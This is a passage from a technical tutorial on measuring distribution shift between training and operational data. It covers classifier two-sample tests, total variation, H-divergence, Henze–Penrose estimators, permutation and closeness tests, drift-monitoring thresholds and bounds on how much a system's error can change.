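A guarantee about means also requires assuming a limit on the features' range or variance. Without one, a thousandth of Q could lie at a million and raise a feature's mean by 1,000, and a sample of 1,000 would have a 37% chance of missing those values. Many features, such as pixel values, have a known range, but a limit on the density ratio is much harder to justify.

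KL divergence is also easy to estimate under strong enough assumptions. If both environments are normal with independent features of variance 1, KL is half the squared distance between their means. The same 1,000 situations from each then give an estimate of 20 nats with a standard deviation of about 0.3. The 500 million situations are needed only if the analyst makes no assumptions, which few analysts do.

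But the sample can't confirm the assumption of normality that makes the estimate so precise. If the true environment were the mixture, 37% of samples would contain no situation from P, and no test of normality could distinguish them from samples of Q. The estimate would still be about 20 nats, although the true value would be 6.9. The result also depends on knowing the variances and correlations. For normal distributions in general, the KL formula needs the inverse of Q's covariance matrix, and 1,000 situations are too few to estimate that inverse for 1,000 features.

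## Training a classifier to tell the environments apart

An analyst can compare two environments by training a classifier to guess which one a situation came from. The classifier's accuracy on new data gives a lower bound on total variation, and its predicted probabilities give an estimate of the density ratio, which can be used to estimate KL divergence. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) traces the idea to work by Friedman in the early 2000s.

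### The procedure

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the usual version:

1. Take equal numbers of situations from P and Q, and label each with its environment.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a held-out set.
3. Train a classifier to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out set.
5. Compare that accuracy with what guessing would give.

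If P and Q are identical, every guess is right with probability ½. The accuracy on n held-out situations is then roughly normal with mean ½ and standard deviation 1/(2√n). For n = 1,000 the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy above 52.6% is significant at the 5% level.

Situations used to train the classifier can't also be used for the test, which may be why the trained classifier in *Failing Loudly* detected only 1% of shifts from ten images. The method can do well with more data. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared research papers on different topics, using 138 to 394 held-out papers for each of five pairs of topics. Their neural network detected the difference in practically every trial, while the full MMD test detected it in 88% to 100% of trials, depending on the pair.

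Accuracy also ignores the classifier's confidence, since a guess made at 51% counts the same as one at 99%. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists the resulting loss of statistical power as a drawback. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) instead uses a rank-sum statistic, which measures whether situations from one sample tend to score higher than those from the other. For "shifted", with the best possible classifier and 100 held-out situations from each environment, accuracy averages 2.8 standard deviations above chance and the rank-sum statistic averages 3.4. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (Cai, Goggin and Jiang, 2019) builds its statistic from the predicted probabilities, so that the test approximates a likelihood-ratio test.

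### From accuracy to total variation

Balanced accuracy is the average of a classifier's accuracy on P and its accuracy on Q. If A is the set of situations that the classifier assigns to Q, then

balanced accuracy = ½ (1 − P(A)) + ½ Q(A) = ½ + ½ (Q(A) − P(A))

The largest value of Q(A) − P(A) is the total variation (TV), so the best possible balanced accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. That accuracy is 59.9% for "shifted", 50.05% for "rare new inputs" and 100% for "reshaped".

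A trained classifier uses only one set A, which may not be the best one, so twice its true balanced accuracy, minus 1, is a lower bound on total variation. A held-out estimate can exceed the true accuracy by chance, so *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) subtracts a margin for sampling error. For "shifted", with the best classifier and 1,000 held-out situations from each environment, this method typically gives a lower bound of 0.16 with 95% confidence, compared with a true total variation of 0.197.

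Low accuracy doesn't show that the environments are close. In the earlier example, night and rain are independent in P, but in Q each occurs only with the other. A classifier that uses only one of the two features gets 50%. A linear classifier can pick out rainy nights and gets 62.5%. A classifier that can check whether night and rain are both present or both absent gets 75%, the maximum for a total variation of 0.5.

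Whether a classifier detects a difference can also depend on the cut-off, the probability above which it assigns a situation to Q. Michel and Näf drew 10,000 situations from each of two environments with 12 features. Q was the same as P except that 1% of its situations came from a normal distribution centred elsewhere. They trained a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) on separate data. With a cut-off of 0.5, its accuracy was 49.9%, because it was guessing on the 99% of situations that the environments share. With a cut-off of 0.7, it assigned 75 situations from Q and 13 from P to Q, a difference that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. An analyst who tries many cut-offs will find some that look good by chance, so Michel and Näf also derive a lower limit on the total variation that allows for the search. In this example the limit was 0.0022,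 and the true total variation is about 0.0097.

### The H-divergence and the proxy A-distance

Since the accuracy depends on what the classifier can express, one option is to build that into the distance. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, define the H-divergence for a class H of classifiers as

d_H(P, Q) = 2 × sup over h in H of |P(h = 1) − Q(h = 1)|

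This is twice the total variation, computed only over events that some classifier in H can pick out. In the example of night and rain, it is 0 for classifiers that use one feature, 0.5 for linear ones and 1 for those that can check whether the two occur together. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove a related result, that every mean-difference distance equals minus the lowest risk, under a suitable loss, of a classifier whose decision function is in the class F.

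The restriction makes the H-divergence possible to estimate. Total variation is hard to estimate because some event separates any two continuous samples, but classifiers in a limited class can't pick out arbitrary sets of points. The VC dimension v measures this limit as the size of the largest set of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. With m situations from each environment, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

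d_H(P, Q) ≤ sample value + 4 √( (v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m )

Linear classifiers on 768 features have a VC dimension of 769. At 95% confidence, the margin is 3.5 with 10,000 situations from each environment, which is too large to be useful because the H-divergence never exceeds 2. With a million situations from each, the margin falls to 0.42.

Unlike the accuracy of one classifier, this gives an upper limit. But the sample value has to come from the best classifier in H, and even approximating the best linear classifier's error is computationally intractable in general. Analysts therefore train an ordinary classifier and report the proxy A-distance:

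proxy A-distance = 2 (1 − 2 × error)

The distance ranges from 0, when the classifier does no better than chance, to 2, when it makes no errors. The best classifier for "shifted" gives a distance of 0.39.

In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues used the proxy to compare financial news with biomedical abstracts. They also trained a program to label each word's part of speech in the news, then tested it on the abstracts.

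| Representation | Proxy A-distance | Error on the abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 million original features | 1.796 | 0.253 |
| 200 random combinations of them | 0.223 | 0.561 |
| 200 combinations learned from both kinds of text | 0.211 | 0.216 |

The random combinations made the two kinds of text hard to tell apart, but also lost much of the information needed to label words. A small distance is therefore reassuring only if the representation keeps the information needed for the task. Ben-David and colleagues later used a version of the H-divergence to bound a model's error in a new environment.

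### From probabilities to density ratios and KL

Suppose c(x) is the probability that a situation x in the training set came from Q, and the training set has n_P situations from P and n_Q from Q. By Bayes' rule,

q(x) / p(x) = (n_P / n_Q) × c(x) / (1 − c(x))

With 10,000 situations from P and 1,000 from Q, a predicted probability of 0.2 means odds of 0.25 and a density ratio of 2.5.

Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, average the logarithm of this ratio over held-out situations from Q to estimate KL(Q‖P). They train one classifier on inputs and labels together, one on inputs alone and one on labels alone, then use the chain rule to separate the kinds of shift:

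KL(x, y) = KL(x) + KL(y given x) = KL(y) + KL(x given y)

In the earlier coughing example, where the share of patients with pneumonia rises from 0.1% to 5%, the total KL is 0.148 nats. The labels alone account for all of it, so the change is label shift. Coughing alone accounts for only 0.008 nats, and the other 0.140 comes from the higher probability of pneumonia given a patient's symptoms.

To get p-values, Maia Polo and colleagues shuffle the environment labels in the held-out data, in a way that depends on the kind of shift being tested. A poor classifier makes these tests less sensitive but doesn't cause extra false alarms. The test for a change in y given x can still cause extra false alarms, because it relies on an estimated model of that relation. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) tests directly for changes in conditional distributions, using an estimated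 density ratio to adjust a classifier's accuracy.

Maia Polo and colleagues applied their method to monthly credit records from Brazil. From the start of the COVID-19 crisis, more of the total KL came from changes in how often people paid late, both overall and given their financial history. The researchers suggest that relief measures such as longer payment intervals may explain this. The analysis needs labels from both environments, so a bank could run it only after learning who had paid.

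The KL estimate requires calibrated probabilities, which high accuracy doesn't guarantee. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the situations it scores at 0.7 come from Q. If an overconfident classifier doubles the true log odds for "shifted", its accuracy stays at 59.9% but its KL estimate doubles from 0.125 to 0.25 nats. An analyst can detect the overconfidence by averaging the estimated q/p over held-out situations from P. The average should be 1, but here it is 1.28.

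Calibration doesn't guarantee an accurate KL estimate either. If both environments supply the same number of samples, a classifier that gives every situation a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its KL estimate is 0 however far apart the environments are. A calibrated classifier's estimate is in effect the KL divergence between the distributions of its scores in the two environments. By the data-processing inequality, this is at most the true KL divergence, apart from sampling error.

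When the classifier separates the environments almost perfectly, the KL estimate depends on where the software caps its probabilities, not on the data. For "reshaped", the true KL is infinite and a good classifier's probabilities approach 1. A cap of 0.999999 gives an estimate of 13.8 nats, and a cap of 0.999999999 gives 20.7. By the ln N limit, guaranteeing that the KL is at least 13.8 nats would take about a million situations from P.

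An overfitted classifier often gives extreme probabilities even when its predictions are no better than chance. If it gives 0.99 or 0.01 at random, each log ratio is about +4.6 or −4.6. The KL estimate from 100 held-out situations then has a standard error of 0.46 nats, even if the environments are identical.

### The Henze–Penrose divergence

The Henze–Penrose (HP) divergence runs from 0 to 1, and estimating it doesn't require training a classifier. For samples of equal size, it is

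HP(P, Q) = ½ ∫ (p(x) − q(x))² / (p(x) + q(x)) dx

It is an f-divergence, equal to 0 for identical environments and 1 for environments that don't overlap. If c(x) is the probability that x came from Q in an equal mixture, HP is the average of (2c − 1)² over the mixture, and total variation is the average of |2c − 1|. It follows that

HP ≤ TV ≤ √HP

*Empirically Estimable Classification Bounds Based on a Nonparametric Divergence Measure* (Berisha, Wisler and colleagues, 2014) proves the corresponding limits on the lowest possible classification error. For example, an HP divergence of 0.3 means total variation is between 0.3 and 0.55. The exact HP divergence is 0.059 for "shifted", 1 for "reshaped" and 0.0005 for "rare new inputs".

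To estimate HP, Berisha and colleagues pool the samples and build a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every point. They count the links C that join a point from P to a point from Q. With n situations from P and m from Q,

estimate of HP = 1 − C (n + m) / (2nm)

For the sensor readings 7, 0 and 3 in P and 5, 2 and 4 in Q, the tree links neighbouring values. Four of its five links join a reading from P to one from Q, so the estimate of HP is 1 − 4 × 6/18, or −0.33. Small samples can give negative estimates even though HP itself is never negative.

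When the two samples are the same size, another estimator of HP is 2s − 1, where s is the share of situations whose nearest neighbour comes from the same sample. In large samples, a situation and its nearest neighbour have nearly the same c, so they come from the same environment with probability of about c² + (1 − c)², and 2s − 1 approaches HP.

Both estimators depend on distances between situations, so they work less well with many features. Yasaei Sekeh, Noshad and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence Rates for Empirical Estimation of Binary Classification Bounds*, prove an upper bound on the tree estimator's bias. For the smoothest densities they consider, the bound falls as N^(−1/(2d)), where N is the number of situations and d is the number of features. Halving the bound takes 64 times as much data with 3 features and about a million times as much with 10, though the actual bias may fall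 faster. *A Dimension-Independent discriminant between distributions* (2018) pairs situations by optimal matching instead of building a tree, and presents this as a way to avoid the dependence on the number of features.

Even with a perfect embedding, HP can be near 0 when the training data lack some of the operational inputs. It is only 0.0005 for "rare new inputs", where the training data contain no examples of the new value. DataEval's *Divergence*, a documentation page for the library's HP estimators, nevertheless states that a value near 0 confirms that the training data cover the operational data well, though it warns that a poor embedding can also produce such a value.

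### Leakage, duplicates and unequal samples

A classifier will use anything that differs between the samples, including how they were recorded. If the samples come from different years and the files include dates, it can reach 100% accuracy from the dates alone. Lopez-Paz and Oquab had a similar problem when they compared real photographs with images from generators of varying quality. On raw pixels, every test separated the two almost perfectly, however good the images looked, because the generated ones contained a faint checkerboard pattern. They were able to rank the generators when they replaced the raw pixels with features from a network trained on natural photographs.

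The usual sign of such leakage is near-perfect accuracy that stays the same when the environments become more or less alike. An analyst can check which features the classifier relies on most, remove any that are irrelevant to the system, and retrain the classifier. If the accuracy then falls to 55%, most of the apparent difference came from the removed features.

Duplicates let a classifier score well by memorising. Suppose P and Q are identical, but 20% of held-out situations are copies of training situations from the same environment. A classifier that memorises those and guesses on the rest gets 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 60%, about the same as the best classifier for "shifted". Near-copies, such as consecutive video frames, have a similar effect. The false signal disappears when the analyst removes copies and keeps all data from each drive, patient or user in either the training set or the held-out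 set. If the copies come from the other environment, memorising gives wrong answers, so an accuracy clearly below 50% also suggests duplicates. Exact copies also cause a problem for the HP tree, which is guaranteed to be unique only when all distances between points differ.

With 9,000 situations from P and 1,000 from Q, a classifier that always answers P has an accuracy of 90%. Its balanced accuracy is only 50%, but a classifier trained on such unequal samples may still miss a real difference. For "shifted", the most accurate classifier at these proportions answers Q only when x is above about 4.6, which almost never happens, so its balanced accuracy is also about 50%. A classifier with this fault assigns nearly every situation to the larger sample. Michel and Näf show that the fault can be fixed by answering Q whenever the estimated probability of Q is above Q's share of the training data,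 which here is 0.1, instead of above 0.5. This brings the best balanced accuracy back to 59.9%. HP's general form allows for unequal samples, but its value depends on their proportions, so HP values are comparable only when those proportions are the same.

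## Deciding whether a measured distance is large

A distance of 0.3 or 40 means little until we know what the same calculation gives for two environments that are identical, or that differ by an acceptable amount. The number depends on units, the number of features, the kernel and the sample size, which is also why a fixed cut-off such as 0.25 for the population stability index is unreliable. An analyst can judge a distance in four steps:

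1. Measure the distance between two halves of a sample from P, to see how much comes from sampling alone.
2. Run a permutation test, to check whether chance could explain the distance between P and Q.
3. Put an interval on the distance, to see how small or large the true value could be.
4. Compare the interval with the distance that a known, accepted shift produces.

### Two samples from the same environment

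*VIBE* (Jääsaari, Hyvönen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of search software, reports this kind of baseline. Each of its datasets has a corpus of stored items and a set of search queries, all represented as lists of numbers. For eight datasets, the paper reports the distance between two samples of the corpus and the distance between the corpus and the queries. The table shows four of them.

| Dataset | Fréchet, within corpus | Fréchet, corpus to queries | Ratio | MMD, within corpus | MMD, corpus to queries | Ratio |
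|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (text passages, questions) | 0.038 | 0.53 | 14 | 0.0022 | 0.208 | 95 |
| Yandex (images, text queries) | 0.028 | 0.51 | 18 | 0.0010 | 0.085 | 85 |
| CQADupStack (forum posts, MUVERA version) | 6.13 | 47.3 | 8 | 0.0011 | 0.234 | 210 |
| Llama-3-8B (a language model's internal vectors) | 0.19 | 32.7 | 170 | 0.0014 | 0.802 | 570 |

Of the four datasets, the forum dataset has the largest raw Fréchet distance between its queries and its corpus, but the smallest relative to its baseline, the distance between two samples of the same corpus. The forum baseline is 6.13, more than ten times the distance between HotpotQA's passages and its questions. The forum dataset's raw values are probably large partly because it has 5,120 features, against 640 for HotpotQA, and the Fréchet distance adds up differences over all of them. The MMD baselines differ much less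 between datasets, ranging from 0.0010 to 0.0022.

The ratio doesn't measure how large the distance is either, because it depends on the number of samples. The Fréchet distance within a corpus is mostly sampling bias, which halves when the number of samples doubles, while a large distance to the queries hardly changes. Doubling the samples would therefore nearly double the ratio. A ratio of 14 shows that sampling alone is a poor explanation for the distance, but not that the queries are 14 times too different.

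For the same reason, the baseline samples need to be the same size as the samples being compared. In the earlier example with 768 independent features, two samples of 1,000 from identical environments have an expected squared mean distance of about 1.5. Splitting one sample of 1,000 into halves of 500 gives a baseline of about 3.1, which may lead an analyst to dismiss a real difference as noise.

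The baseline distance also depends on how one splits the sample. Random halves of a month contain the same mix of weekdays and weekends, so the distance between them reflects sampling alone. The distance between two weeks also includes variation that the system already handles. An engineer who wants to know whether this week is unusual needs a baseline that compares weeks.

### A permutation test by hand

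A permutation test compares the observed distance with the distances found after shuffling the labels "P" and "Q". If the environments are identical and the situations are independent, every way of assigning the labels is equally likely.

Suppose a sensor gives the readings 1, 2, 3 and 5 in P, and 4, 6, 7 and 8 in Q. Matching them in order gives gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 3, so the Wasserstein distance is 3.5. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight readings "P" and the other four "Q". Grouping 1, 2, 3 and 4 together gives a distance of 4, the observed grouping gives 3.5, and every other grouping gives 3 or less. Swapping the labels leaves the distance unchanged, so the two largest distances each occur twice. Therefore 4 of the 70 labellings give a distance of at least 3.5, and the p-value is 4/70, or 0.057.

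This means that if the environments were identical, 5.7% of labellings would give a distance at least as large as the one observed. The 5.7% is not the probability that the environments are identical. A p-value just above 0.05 also doesn't show that they are close, because eight readings are very little evidence. With three readings from each environment, the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.1, so the result could never be significant at the 5% level.

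Larger samples have too many labellings to list, so analysts draw some at random. If b of m shuffles give a distance at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

If b of m shuffles reach the observed distance, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1). With b = 12 and m = 999, this is 13/1,000 = 0.013. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why b/m is wrong. The observed labelling is one of the possible labellings, so if the environments are identical, its distance is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking. With 20 shuffles, b/m is at most 0.05 when b is 0 or 1. For identical environments this happens 2 times in 21, so an analyst who rejects at that threshold has a false alarm rate of 9.5%.

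The same procedure works for any of the distances described so far, provided that the analyst shuffles whole groups when situations are grouped.

### Detectably different or far apart

A p-value depends on the amount of data as well as on the distance. Suppose Q is P shifted by 0.01 standard deviations. With a million situations from each environment, the difference in means is typically about seven standard errors, which gives a p-value of around 10⁻¹². But total variation is only 0.004, so no failure rate can differ between P and Q by more than 0.4 percentage points.

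With small samples, a test can also miss a difference that matters. With 10 situations from P and 10 from "shifted", a test of the means at the 5% level detects the difference only about 20% of the time. A system that fails whenever x is above 0.25 would fail in 40% of situations from P and 60% from "shifted". Adding many unchanged features makes such a difference even harder to detect with MMD or the mean distance.

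A confidence interval distinguishes a real difference from a large one better than a p-value does. If 100 situations from each environment give an estimated shift of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 0.78. For normal distributions with variance 1, that corresponds to a total variation between 0.09 and 0.30. The difference is real, but the data are consistent with a maximum change in failure rate of anywhere from 9 to 30 percentage points.

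For MMD², the usual interval is the unbiased estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the estimate being roughly normally distributed, which holds in large samples when the environments differ. For "shifted" with h = 1, the true MMD² is 0.047. With 1,000 situations from each environment, the standard error is about 0.009, so an estimate of 0.047 has an interval from 0.029 to 0.065.

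With 100 from each, the standard error is 0.030 and the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.11. The interval includes zero, but a permutation test on the same data would usually reject the hypothesis that the environments are identical, because estimates for identical environments vary by only about 0.008. The interval is wider because the estimate is noisier when the environments differ. The normal approximation is also poor when the true distance is near zero. The permutation test is therefore the better way to check for any difference, and the interval is more useful once the difference is clear.

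### Testing against a tolerated distance

Closeness testing replaces the null hypothesis "P and Q are identical" with "the distance between P and Q is at most ε", where ε is the largest distance the analyst will accept. Rejecting the new hypothesis means concluding that the environments are more than ε apart.

The tolerance, ε, can come from a shift that people have already accepted. In *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) give the example of two photograph collections, ImageNet and Pascal VOC. Models trained on ImageNet can still do well on Pascal VOC, so the distance between the collections can serve as ε. If no such pair exists, Zhou and colleagues suggest gradually adding noise to one sample and using the largest amount that still seems negligible. The kernel and its bandwidth have to stay the same throughout, and the reference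 samples need to be large, because any error in ε carries over to the test.

Shuffling the labels no longer gives a valid cut-off, because it shows how distances behave when the environments are identical, whereas this null hypothesis allows them to differ. Zhou and colleagues instead use the normal approximation, which at the 5% level gives a cut-off of

ε + 1.645 × standard error

Suppose the engineers have already accepted a shift of 0.4 standard deviations, for which MMD² is 0.030 with h = 1. The table gives the cut-offs for comparing P with "shifted". The last column is for the reverse test, which starts by assuming that the environments are too far apart.

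| Situations from each environment | Standard error | Too far if the estimate is above | Close enough if the estimate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.079 | −0.019 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.015 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.035 | 0.025 |

An estimate of 0.047 is above the limit with 1,000 situations from each environment, but inconclusive with 100.

Zhou and colleagues recommend reading a failure to reject as "within tolerance", but this is too generous with small samples. With 100 situations from each environment, any estimate up to 0.079 would pass, which is more than two and a half times the tolerance. With less data, even larger estimates would pass. Someone who wants to claim that a test bench is close enough to real use needs a test in which a rejection is evidence of closeness. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops such tests, including one for MMD that rejects when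 the statistic is small.

### Equal MMD, different p-values

Zhou and colleagues also question whether pairs of environments with the same MMD² are equally close. They constructed pairs of distributions with 30 features, where each distribution was a mixture of 30 normal distributions and every pair had an MMD² of 0.005 under a Gaussian kernel with h = 1. When they ran two-sample tests with samples of 50, the p-values still varied from pair to pair. The p-values were lower when situations from the same environment were more similar to one another on average, which the researchers link to changes in the standard deviation of the MMD estimate.

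Their proposed remedy, norm-adaptive MMD (NAMMD), divides by a quantity that is smaller for such concentrated environments:

NAMMD(P, Q) = MMD²(P, Q) / (4K − E k(x, x′) − E k(y, y′))

K is the kernel's largest value, which is 1 for a Gaussian kernel. If the situations within each environment are nearly identical, the denominator is close to 2, and an MMD² of 0.005 gives a NAMMD of about 0.0025. If they are widely scattered, the denominator is close to 4, and the NAMMD is about 0.00125. For "shifted", NAMMD is 0.047 / 2.85, or about 0.017.

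Normalising can change the ratio between two distances by a factor of 2 at most, because the denominator always lies between 2 and 4. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments on five datasets, closeness tests with NAMMD had an average power only 0.3 to 2.7 percentage points higher than tests with MMD using the same kernel, depending on the tolerance. Their proof that NAMMD has more power applies only when the tested pair is more concentrated than the reference pair.

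A p-value reflects the noise in an estimate as well as the distance, so two pairs of environments can be equally far apart even though one distance is easier to detect from 50 situations. The varying p-values are therefore not in themselves a fault in MMD. NAMMD gives the pair whose distance is easier to detect a larger value, whether or not that pair is worse for a particular system.

### Fixed and calibrated thresholds in monitoring

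Pullu and colleagues tested two monitors for false alarms by making 60 comparisons between image samples with no shift, 30 from MNIST and 30 from CIFAR-10. One monitor raised an alarm whenever the sliced Wasserstein distance exceeded a fixed 0.05. Its false alarm rate was between 50% and 100%, depending on the sample size. The other monitor used an approximate MMD, which replaces the kernel with 500 randomly chosen waves, and set its threshold with 200 shuffles. Its false alarm rate was compatible with the intended 5% at every sample size. Sixty comparisons give only a rough estimate, since three false alarms would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 14%, but they are enough to rule out a 5% rate for the fixed threshold.

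As with the population stability index, no fixed threshold suits every sample size. In the earlier example with 768 normal features, two samples of 100 situations from identical environments had a sliced distance of about 0.18. Reducing that to 0.05 would take roughly 1,300 situations from each environment.

On the Trendyol retail data, the same fixed threshold raised an alarm on about 10% of the blocks that the researchers had left unchanged, and the approximate MMD did so on 3.2%. Instead of shuffling the data to set the MMD threshold this time, the researchers took the 99th percentile of the distances between the reference sample and the 29 blocks before the first change (0.0029), and rounded it up to 0.003. The average distance for those blocks was 0.0002. The threshold was largely determined by the one block that had made all their tests spike. Its product collections were 19% larger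 on average than those in the reference data, while the blocks on either side differed from the reference by less than 2%. The 3.2% figure includes the 29 blocks, so it partly tests the threshold on the same data used to set it.

An exact MMD test with 200 shuffles did far worse on these data, raising an alarm on 98% of the unchanged blocks. Pullu and colleagues suspect the cause was the bandwidth, which they re-estimated for each block. The blocks may instead really have differed from the reference sample, which came from a separate table and contained different identifiers. Pullu and colleagues note that unchanged blocks may differ naturally, so an alarm on one isn't necessarily a false alarm in the statistical sense. If these blocks did differ, the permutation test worked as intended but detected differences of little use to the people monitoring the system. A threshold based on ordinary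 blocks allows for such differences.

### How many situations reveal a rare input

In "rare new inputs", where one situation in a thousand is a 10, the probability that n situations from Q contain no 10 is 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5% at

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

If new inputs make up 0.1% of situations, an analyst needs to check about 3,000 situations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. An analyst who sees none in 3,000 can say with 95% confidence that new inputs make up no more than about 0.1% of situations.

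If an analyst knows that P is a standard normal distribution, a single 10 in the sample from Q is enough to show that Q differs from P. But if the analyst has only a sample of equal size from P, a single 10 is not enough, because it would be equally likely to land in either sample if the two distributions were the same. A permutation test on the number of 10s becomes significant at the 5% level only when there are at least six and all of them are in the sample from Q, which gives a p-value of 2 × (½)⁶ = 0.031. It takes about 10,500 situations from Q to have a 95% chance of drawing at least six. A larger sample from P helps. If it is 100 times the size of the sample from Q, a single 10 would land in the smaller sample by chance only once in 101 times.

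Most summary distances need far more data. The new inputs raise the mean by 0.01. Even if the analyst knows the mean of P exactly, it takes about 42,000 situations from Q for 0.01 to equal 1.96 standard errors, and a test on that sample would detect the difference only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 86,000 situations from Q, or about 165,000 from each environment if the mean of P also has to be estimated from a sample. MMD with h = 1 needs even more, because the true MMD² is no larger than its chance variation until both samples reach about 490,000.

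An analyst worried about rare inputs should therefore also look at individual situations, for example by listing those in the sample from Q that are furthest from anything in the sample from P. Here, any 10s in the sample from Q would be at the top of the list.

### Testing many features, every day

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in one out of twenty comparisons between identical environments, so an analyst who tests 768 features separately should expect about 38 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each feature to 0.05 / 768, or about 0.000065.

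A permutation test with too few shuffles can never reach that threshold. With m shuffles, every p-value is a multiple of 1/(m + 1), as *permApprox* (2026) points out. The smallest possible p-value with 999 shuffles is therefore 0.001, and reaching 0.000065 takes at least 15,359 shuffles. Using b/m instead removes this limit but creates a worse problem, because p-values can then be exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth consider a study that tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene differs between the groups, about 30 will have b = 0 and therefore a p-value of zero, which stays significant after any correction.

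An analyst can avoid running so many shuffles by putting the features on a common scale, applying each shuffle of the situations to all features at once, and recording the largest distance from each shuffle. After 999 shuffles, the analyst compares each feature's observed distance with the 95th percentile of these largest distances. This keeps the chance of any false alarm near 5% and accounts for correlations between features, which the Bonferroni correction ignores.

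Testing every day has the same effect. If the tests are independent, 30 daily tests at the 5% level have a 79% chance of raising at least one false alarm, and a year of them will raise about 18. Lowering the threshold to 0.001 reduces this to about one every three years but delays the detection of real shifts. Daily tests usually share one reference sample, so they aren't independent. If that sample is unusual, every day's data will look different from it, and waiting for a second alarm before acting won't help. Pullu and colleagues used one reference for all 50 of their blocks, so they treat the error margins on their alarm rates as approximate.

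Repeatedly testing a sample as it grows is a related mistake. An analyst who tests for a difference in means at ten equally spaced sample sizes, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, will find a "significant" difference between identical environments about 19% of the time. The analyst can avoid this by fixing the sample size in advance or by dividing the 0.05 threshold among the planned tests.

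## Whether a distance predicts a loss of performance

The system may do just as well in Q even when the distance is clearly larger than chance would produce. Upper limits on the drop in performance can be proved, given assumptions about the labels and the loss function. Published experiments have given conflicting results on whether larger distances go with larger drops in practice.

### The largest possible change in error

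Suppose the labelling rule is the same in P and Q, meaning that each situation has the same correct answer, or the same probability of each answer, in both. For any classifier that gives yes-or-no answers, Zellinger and colleagues prove that

largest |error in Q − error in P| over all labelling rules = TV(P, Q)

The probability of an error in each situation lies between 0 and 1, so the average error can't differ between P and Q by more than the total variation. A labelling rule reaches this limit if it makes the classifier wrong exactly on the event whose probability rises most from P to Q. In "shifted", that event is x above 0.25, and the error rises by 19.7 percentage points, from about 40% to 60%.

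If a classifier has a realistic error of 5% in P, the worst case for "shifted" is that all the errors are above 1.645, where Q exceeds P by the largest factor. The error in Q is then 12.6%. If all the errors are below −1.645 instead, the error falls to 1.6%, so the classifier can get worse or better at the same distance. Total variation alone would allow an error of up to 24.7%, because it doesn't depend on where P and Q differ.

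An analyst who knows only the KL divergence can first use Pinsker's inequality to convert it into an upper bound on total variation distance. One who knows only moments can use Zellinger and colleagues' moment bound if its strict conditions hold.

### When the labels disagree

If the labelling rule changes too, the bound needs an extra term. Ben-David and colleagues proved a result of this form for any classifier f in a class H:

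error_Q(f) ≤ error_P(f) + TV(P, Q) + λ

Here λ is the smallest value of error_P(h) + error_Q(h) that any classifier h in H can achieve. To see why the bound holds, let h be a classifier that achieves this minimum. In Q, f can be wrong only where h is wrong or where f and h disagree. The probability that they disagree is at most TV higher in Q than in P. In P, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which has probability at most error_P(f) + error_P(h). Adding these up gives the bound.

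Zellinger and colleagues state the bound with the L1 difference, which is twice the total variation, but the total variation is enough for this argument. The argument also uses only events of the form "f and h disagree", so Ben-David and colleagues could replace total variation with a version of the H-divergence restricted to such events. This version can be estimated from samples.

In the earlier moderation example, the inputs don't change, so total variation is 0. If the new rule bans an additional 10% of posts, a classifier that was perfect under the old rule is now wrong about that 10%. Any classifier must be wrong about each of those posts under one of the two rules, so λ is 0.1 and the bound is exact. But estimating λ requires labels from Q.

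Computing the distance on a representation can also make the labelling rule differ between P and Q. In the example of the embedding that couldn't separate wet roads from icy ones, ice is equally dangerous in P and Q. But 20% of "shiny" roads are icy in P and 80% in Q, so the probability of danger given the embedding is higher in Q. The distance on the embedding is 0, so λ has to account for all the extra crashes.

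### Bounds from other mean-difference distances

Let ℓ(x) be the system's average loss in situation x, such as the cost of its mistakes there. If ℓ is B times some function in the class F, then

|E_Q ℓ − E_P ℓ| ≤ B × d_F(P, Q)

For the Wasserstein distance, B is the steepest slope of the loss. For MMD, B is the size of the loss in the space that the kernel defines.

The analyst usually knows d_F but not B. The loss depends on the system, the correct answers and the scoring rule, and B depends on the loss everywhere, including between the tested situations. If the failure probability rises from 0 to 1 over a range of width w, its slope must be at least 1/w somewhere in that range. The Wasserstein distance for "shifted" is 0.5, so with a steady rise over w = 2 the failure rate can change by at most 25 percentage points. With w = 0.1 the limit is 500 points, which is useless because a failure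 rate can't change by more than 100. A system that switches abruptly from working to failing has no finite B for either the Wasserstein distance or MMD with a Gaussian kernel, since both classes contain only continuous functions.

Test results can put a lower limit on B but not an upper one. If two situations 0.1 apart have losses of 0 and 0.5, the slope is at least 5 somewhere between them, but it may be steeper between other tested points. For a neural network, multiplying the layers' maximum stretch factors together gives an upper limit on how fast the output can change, but that limit can be very large. For twenty layers that each stretch by at most 2, it is about a million. The correct answer may also change with x, and the network's weights don't limit how fast it does.

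### Returns over a long task

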